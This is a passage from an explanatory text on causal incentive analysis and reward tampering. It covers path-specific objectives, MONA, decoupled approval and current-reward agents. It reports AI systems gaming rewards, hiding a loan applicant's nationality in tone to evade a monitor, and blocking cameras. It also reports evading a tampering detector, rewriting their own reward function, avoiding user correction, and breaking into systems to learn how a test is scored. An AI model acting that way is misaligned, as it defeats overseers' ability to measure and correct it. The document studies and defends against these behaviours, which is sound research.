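An *instrumental control incentive* concerns variables that the agent can influence and that in turn affect its utility. Let U be the total utility and *o* the agent's observations, and let U with the subscript X_d be the utility if X took the value it would have had under another decision *d*, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

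$$E[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E[U \mid o]$$

This amounts to giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which acts only through X. The optimal agent at the water company spends its 10 units of effort on filtering, for a fitted reward of 24. If a second copy of the decision could act only through V and put 10 units into cleaning, the reward would rise to 0.8 × (10 + 30) = 32. V therefore has an instrumental control incentive, even though this agent never cleans the reservoir. The incentive means that the agent could gain utility by influencing V, but it may prefer to gain utility another way.

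A variable X passes the graphical test if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. V, T and P all pass. Because the chain must start at the decision, the test excludes variables that the agent would like to change but can't. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), the 2019 definition gave a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program couldn't bring it about.

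### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests are *sound* and *complete*. Sound means that if a test rules out an incentive, no set of equations that fits the diagram produces it. Complete means that if a test does not rule out an incentive, at least one such set of equations produces it, so no other test that uses only the diagram could correctly rule out more.

A missing path is strong evidence against an incentive, but a path is only weak evidence for one. The water company's diagram is the same whether filtering takes more or less effort than cleaning, although the agent's choice depends on this. A path can also exist without any incentive. If the company sees the filtering and uses the reward 0.8(P − T), filtering affects the reward both by raising P and through the subtraction of T. The two effects cancel exactly, so the agent gains nothing from filtering. The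 test still shows a possible incentive on T because it is based only on the arrows.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* also applies the tests to a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The indirect chain runs from the decision through opinions to utility, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

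Suppose the system can show ten gardening posts or ten angry political posts. The user would click on 50% of the gardening posts, which don't change anyone's opinions. The user would click on only 30% of the political posts at first, but would become angrier after two of them and click on 80% of the rest.

| Series | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gardening | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 |
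| Political | 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 = 7 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |

A system that maximizes actual clicks shows the political posts. These posts would have earned 3 clicks instead of 7 if they had not changed the user's opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the changed opinions to the utility node, and the system shows the gardening posts, which get the company two fewer clicks per series. The system still adapts its posts to the user, because the model reflects the user's original opinions. But it gains nothing from learning more about the user than the model contains, so the original opinions themselves lose their value of information.

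The result depends on how developers train the click model. If they use records of complete political series, the model will learn that users click on 70% of political posts on average. It will then predict 7 clicks, and the system will choose the political posts again, even though the diagram has no path through changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The company can collect the data for this by showing single posts at random to new users.

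### Cutting a path without removing a variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this solution. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs might be. A *path-specific objective* scores an action *a* by

$$E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

where Z is the delicate variable and its subscript *ā* is a default action. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves while Z takes the value it would have had under the default.

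Designers can estimate that value by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how Z changes naturally, or by holding Z at its starting value, as the click predictor does with opinions. For the water company, the delicate variable is T and the default is no filtering. Setting T to 0 removes its contribution to the test result, which leaves a reward of 0.8(P − T). The analyst learned this same reward earlier from records in which filtering varied independently. The company can write it down without those records, but it has to know that filtering is possible and how much it raises the result.

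Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. It can still react to the person's position, so it takes the short way if the person ends up in the river for another reason. With a 10% chance of a random action at each step, it sometimes pushes the person by accident, and it averages 1.43 points.

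Removing the incentive does not prevent side effects. If the user in the previous example had originally clicked on 60% of political posts, the click predictor would favour political posts by 6 to 5, and the user would still become angrier. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because users kept seeing the same topics.

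The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers side effects of optimal behaviour as well as influence that raises utility. It also gives a sound and complete test for this incentive, which designers can use to check whether a redesigned system might still affect opinions.

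The objective is also difficult to estimate. It combines the user's response to one action with the opinions the same user would have had after a different action, and no experimenter can observe both in the same person. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, for effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect. Designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

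### Drawing the right graph

The tests assume that the diagram is correct. A designer who did not know about filtering would draw a single path from effort through clean water to the reward. Applying the tests to that diagram would show no way to raise the reward without cleaning the water, even though the company could do so by filtering.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe how to build a causal diagram from a coarse, qualitative understanding of a system, so designers do not need to know the equations. Everitt and colleagues add that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices, such as which data the agent sees and what its reward depends on. Knowing these choices covers the click predictor's reward well, but it does not help designers work out how people's opinions change or what uses an agent might find for a sample bottle.

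*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that automates part of drawing the diagram. It adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows to the node from that variable and its direct effects. The algorithm takes a causal graph and a statement of what has value as inputs, so it cannot find a causal path that is missing from the graph.

Another possibility is to extract the causal model from the agent, since Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned one. Carey doubts this will be enough in practice. Real systems cope with only some changes to their environment, so they may have learned only part of the model. What they have learned is also spread across thousands or millions of network weights. Carey says the need for causal knowledge is one reason few experiments have used these incentive concepts.

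### Several decisions

Most of the theorems cover one decision, but a robot or chatbot makes many. Designers can analyze one decision while holding the others fixed, or treat the whole policy as a single choice. Everitt and colleagues note that the first option ignores how later choices would adapt, while the second no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) provides a complete test for value of information in soluble diagrams, which can include several decisions. A diagram is *soluble* if, at each decision, the agent knows everything relevant about its earlier decisions and what it observed when making them. An agent that forgets useful observations can violate this condition. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) extends part of the proof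 to insoluble diagrams, but Carey describes the full problem as open. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) uses diagrams with several agents to model an adversary that makes its own strategic decisions.

The single-decision test can also miss influence that arises through training. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions to maximize the score a critic gives them. No chain of arrows leads from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. Yet Everitt and colleagues observe that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned to predict real rewards. The click predictor would have the same problem if the company kept retraining it on clicks from users whose opinions had already changed.

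*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the diagrams to reinforcement learning over several steps. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, so it may take an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to pass. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximize only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing its results. The agent then has no control incentive over later states or rewards, though it still has one over the approval.

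One test of MONA used a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, so its code earned a high measured reward but did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code did better on the hidden tests.

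In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for applicants it should reject. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

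The hidden signalling returned when a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished the task and the score of the result was used as the approval. As with the critic, a score that tracks real outcomes brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

MONA cannot stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The agent also will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize as good, such as AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol.

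### When the system does not optimize the drawn utility

The tests describe optimal policies, but training often produces policies that aren't optimal. In the brake-light example, the utility is agreement with the driver, who reacts only to pedestrians. If the diagram shows the network observing the pedestrian, the light has no value of information and no response incentive. The trained network still relies on the light because it sometimes misjudges whether a pedestrian is there. A better diagram would show the network observing the detector's imperfect report instead of the pedestrian, and the test would then show a possible response incentive on the light. But the designer has to know what the network can recognize to draw that diagram.

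A competent system can also pursue something other than the utility shown in the diagram, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish such misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective. Redrawing the objective addresses only reward hacking, and no one could have predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour from a diagram of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that a model that has acquired a certain character may exploit its reward in ways that its reinforcement learning did not encourage.

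Describing an incentive to a model does not make the model optimize it either. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 assistant tasks and found that incentives written into the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. A designer who drew the promised reward as a utility node would have predicted an effect that the experiment did not detect.

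Designers can check a trained system directly by changing one variable and seeing whether its decisions change, as in the loan experiment. This works even if the system is not optimal, but it covers only the variables that someone thinks to change.

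## Agents that change how their reward is produced

The water company's agent raises its reward by filtering samples, without changing the reward formula. An agent with access to the company's computers could instead change the formula, or mislead the people whose judgements the company uses to update it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces a reward. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the function itself or the feedback that trains it. Rats in a 1954 experiment did something similar when they pressed a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centre, and forgot to eat and sleep. An agent tampers with the function's inputs if it leaves the function alone but gives it false information about the world. For example,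 a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

### Tampering and exploiting a flawed score

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process. Tien and colleagues' robot arm earned reward by spinning. Its reward model worked as trained and received accurate inputs, but gave the wrong score. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as tampering.

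| What the agent does | Type |
|---|---|
| Edits the program that calculates its reward | Reward-function tampering |
| Changes what its users will approve of in future | Reward-function tampering, through feedback |
| Filters a water sample | Input tampering |
| Blocks a camera that monitors the task | Input tampering |
| Spins a robot arm to earn a bonus for speed | Exploiting a flawed score |
| Writes code that outputs the expected test answers | Exploiting a flawed score |

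Flattery can exploit a flawed score or change the feedback process itself. An assistant exploits the score if it flatters users who already like flattery. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that changes the feedback process by making its users easier to satisfy over time, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings.

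Whether an agent's influence counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, and an assistant influences its user's feedback whenever it asks a question. Everitt and colleagues therefore count influence as tampering only if it breaks a condition that the designers rely on. An observer who does not know those conditions cannot tell whether the agent is tampering.

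### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare different kinds of agent on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step *t*, the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The correct values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each control one value directly, and stepping on either square flips that value between +1 and −1. The agent starts next to the user, and its direct route to the rocks and diamond crosses the user's square, though it can walk around that square.

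The grid has one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the agents end up with these rewards per step:

| Agent | Final value of a rock | Final value of a diamond | What it collects | Reward it receives | Reward people intended |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Protects its current reward | +1 | −1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores future changes to its reward | −1 | +1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

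The standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The causal diagram has a path from its action through the future reward function to the reward. Only the agent that receives the least reward does what people want.

### Judging the future by today's reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to remove that path in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward optimization*. A standard agent choosing an action at time *k* maximizes the first of these sums, and a current-reward agent maximizes the second:

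$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \theta_k)$$

Here *S* is the state of the grid and θ stands for the two values. The second agent scores every future state with its current values. At the start, a diamond counts as −1, so flipping its value would not make a future diamond worth collecting.

The agent still has to predict its own later actions, which will depend on the values it has at that time. Suppose it takes this into account. If it walks over the user's square, it will later collect a diamond and leave the rocks, an outcome worth −1 under its current values. If it walks around the user, it will collect two rocks, which is worth 2, so it avoids the user. A path still leads from its action, through the future reward function and its own later actions, to the states it evaluates with its current values.

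The third agent plans as if the current values would govern all its later choices, which removes the remaining path. It plans to collect two rocks by the direct route, so it walks over the user's square. The user then corrects the values, and from then on the agent plans to collect the diamond.

This agent is indifferent to correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks and never go there. It would also step on a square that flips a value if it lay on the agent's route. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the last two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

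The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent takes future changes into account, without the designer noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, do this, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning do not. Q-learning might therefore accept correction more readily, but the off-policy algorithm in Ashton's experiment was the one that learned to press the barometer button.

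### Three assumptions

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the future reward function. This would fail if a designer added a bonus for running the latest version of the reward function, because the agent could then gain by controlling which version runs.
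- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it provides no clues about what will happen in the world. This fails if users' reactions to a change in the function would teach the agent something useful, because the agent might then make a change to see how they react.

The agent that ignores future changes needs only the first two. It plans as if it would never see later versions of the function, so it does not expect to learn from them.

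### Learning what people intended

Another approach is to let the agent expect corrections but give it no way to choose what it will learn. In *direct learning*, the agent maximizes the reward that people intend. It cannot observe this reward and treats people's feedback as evidence about it. The agent's actions cannot change the intended reward, and feedback affects its success only by improving its later decisions. A direct learner therefore gains from making the feedback more informative, but not from making it more flattering.

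Suppose a direct learner on the grid is 80% sure that people want rocks and not diamonds, and 20% sure of the opposite. If it collects two rocks without asking, it expects a reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per step. If it first learns the truth, it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If it considers the user reliable, it therefore goes to the user as soon as possible.

The same incentive can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone to learn their preferences. Suppose a polite question gets an answer half the time and force always does. Asking politely then has an expected value of 1.5 per step, and using force has 1.8. The agent will use force unless its beliefs about what people want give enough weight to how much they would object.

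Its designers have to supply the starting point for those beliefs. They also have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this relationship from data. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that people want rocks and assumes that 10% of corrections are mistakes. If the user tells it to collect diamonds, the probability that people want diamonds rises to only

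$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.08$$

and the agent goes on collecting rocks. This is the right response if the user really is mistaken, but a designer who chose the wrong numbers could not easily correct the agent.

A *counterfactual reward function* avoids the need to specify that relationship. The agent predicts which reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy, and maximizes that function. On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Its actual actions cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy. The path-specific objectives in the previous section use a default action in the same way.

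The agent may also ignore corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the agent breaks a vase and the user adds a penalty for breaking things. If the agent had followed the safe policy and stayed beside the user, it would have broken nothing and the user would not have added the penalty. The counterfactual reward function therefore omits the penalty.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn what people intend but ignore possible future changes to the learning process when it plans. If the learning went wrong, the user could then switch the agent off without resistance.

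### Giving the reward function false inputs

None of these methods stops an agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the camera covers only four squares. On one square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a small picture to the lens. An agent that covers the view with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area receives more reward than it could get with the one real diamond.

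When the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it with fake diamonds also keeps the agent from seeing where it is going. The agent can still see if the reward function has a separate camera, because it can cover only that one.

Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. The reward function can then withhold the reward if the agent has visited the square that adds fake diamonds. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a reward function that rewards only that sequence will work. On this grid, the sequence is to step up, step right and stop. But a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly, so the method is useful only if the reward function can recognize successes that the designer did not plan. It also cannot prevent reward-function tampering, because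 once the agent replaces the reward function, the original no longer determines the reward.

The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on what it sees. An agent that can remove the pictures from its lens needs to keep track of the real diamond to predict what it will see once they are gone. It therefore still believes the diamond is outside the goal area, so taping up pictures earns no reward.

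The designer must be able to read those beliefs, which may be hard. A system might record 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent might also gain by controlling how its own model of the world changes. It loses that incentive if it plans as if its current model would stay in place, as with the reward function.

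### Separating an action from the feedback on it

Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, a method that works with standard learning algorithms. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent always receives a rating for the action it has just carried out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the ratings are decoupled and the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average ratings are

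$$\text{work: } 1 + 10p \qquad\qquad \text{tamper: } 0 + 10p$$

The reward for working is always 1 higher than the reward for tampering, however often the agent tampers, so training makes tampering less likely. The supervisor does not have to recognize tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampers a fraction *p* of the time. The average rating for tampering is then 10*p*, while the rating for work stays at 1. Training still discourages tampering when the agent does it less than 10% of the time, but above that level tampering is rated higher than work.

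The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks determines the feedback the agent receives, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
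| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Much of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval alone. The four approval agents were *myopic*, meaning they maximized only the rating for the current step. Those without decoupling moved the blocks when they came across them but did not go looking for them.

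The detector seemed reliable before it was used in training, when it caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But the agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The discriminator in Tien and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way. Researchers have reported similar results for language models. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that adding a monitor to the reward can teach a model to hide its behaviour.

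Ratings in the apple task came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. A person would find it harder to give these ratings, because they would have to judge actions that the agent did not carry out, without seeing their results.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA, the method from the previous section, on input tampering. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can score twice.

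Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.90, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 30 steps and earns 1.70. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the second plan. When a MONA agent blocks the camera, it gets no credit for the later points. It gets only the immediate reward of −0.01 and the overseer's approval, which is low because blocking the camera doesn't help with the intended task.

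*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

In these tests, the approval came from a policy already known to be good. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to look more steps ahead to do the task well, but looking too far ahead made it tamper again. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without tampering at some intermediate number of steps.

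Heath replaced the exact approval with a classifier trained on examples. The best version never tampered, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so they may have learned too little to tamper or to complete the task. It is therefore unclear whether tampering would return with more training.

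The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent will find an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. They take this as evidence that MONA need not limit performance. But if the reward is the flawed one from the camera task, the optimal policy blocks the camera. The approval must therefore reflect what the overseer thinks of an action rather than an accurate forecast of the measured reward.

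Consulting better forecasters can defeat this purpose. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice that the agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward.

### A reward can be safe from tampering and still be wrong

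Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't show how to specify a good reward. If the water company's agent judges the future by its current reward formula, it has no reason to edit that formula, but it still filters every sample. The company could instead base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about how clean the reservoir is. Filtering would then earn no reward, but the company would have to find those beliefs inside the system.

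Accurate beliefs don't help if the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing. Tien and colleagues' robot arm would still spin if its reward depended on its belief about its own speed, because that belief would be correct. Decoupled approval likewise protects the supervisor's ratings from the agent but does not improve them. If supervisors overrate answers full of jargon, the agent learns to use jargon.

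Designers can also try to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and colleagues focus on incentives because they do not expect such protection to keep working as agents become more capable. But even after an incentive to tamper is removed, an agent could still tamper by accident or for other reasons, and physical and digital protection would limit this.

### Evidence from language models

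Most studies of language models treat tampering and exploiting flawed scores together. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues has a category for *environment-level* exploitation, which includes rewriting tests and manipulating what a camera shows. Rewriting the tests changes the reward function, while manipulating the camera changes that function's inputs, so different remedies apply.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of older grid tasks. In Tomato Watering, an agent should water tomatoes but can also make them look watered without watering them, which is input tampering. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.3, while its true score was 3.4 out of about 15. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but earns points for stepping on arrows. GPT-5-mini stepped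 on and off the same arrow, which exploits a flawed score without tampering.

The prompts did not state the purpose of the tasks, so some models may have failed because they didn't know what to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its true score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, out of about 45. Models can also score well by accident. Another model did well in a test of whether agents accept being switched off only because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect.

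Reinforcement learning increased the reward that smaller models earned, but their true scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The training tasks did not include Tomato Watering, so this result does not show whether training increases input tampering.

Deng and colleagues studied how reward hacking spreads when models learn to write code. They ran 325 training runs with two known loopholes and recorded when a model exploited one in at least half of its attempts. Models that used a loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Giving the model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and allowing more attempts per problem sped it up. They also built a simulator that predicted when hacking would typically reach that level under new training plans, with an error of about 11%. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems let models train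 almost twice as long before hacking became dominant, but did not remove the incentive to hack.

The clearest case of reward-function tampering comes from a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review treats the result as weak evidence about ordinary systems because the series of tasks was artificial.

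In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Learning how a score works can help an agent tamper with the score or exploit its flaws, though it is not itself tampering. A direct learner seeks different information, because it gains by finding out what people want.
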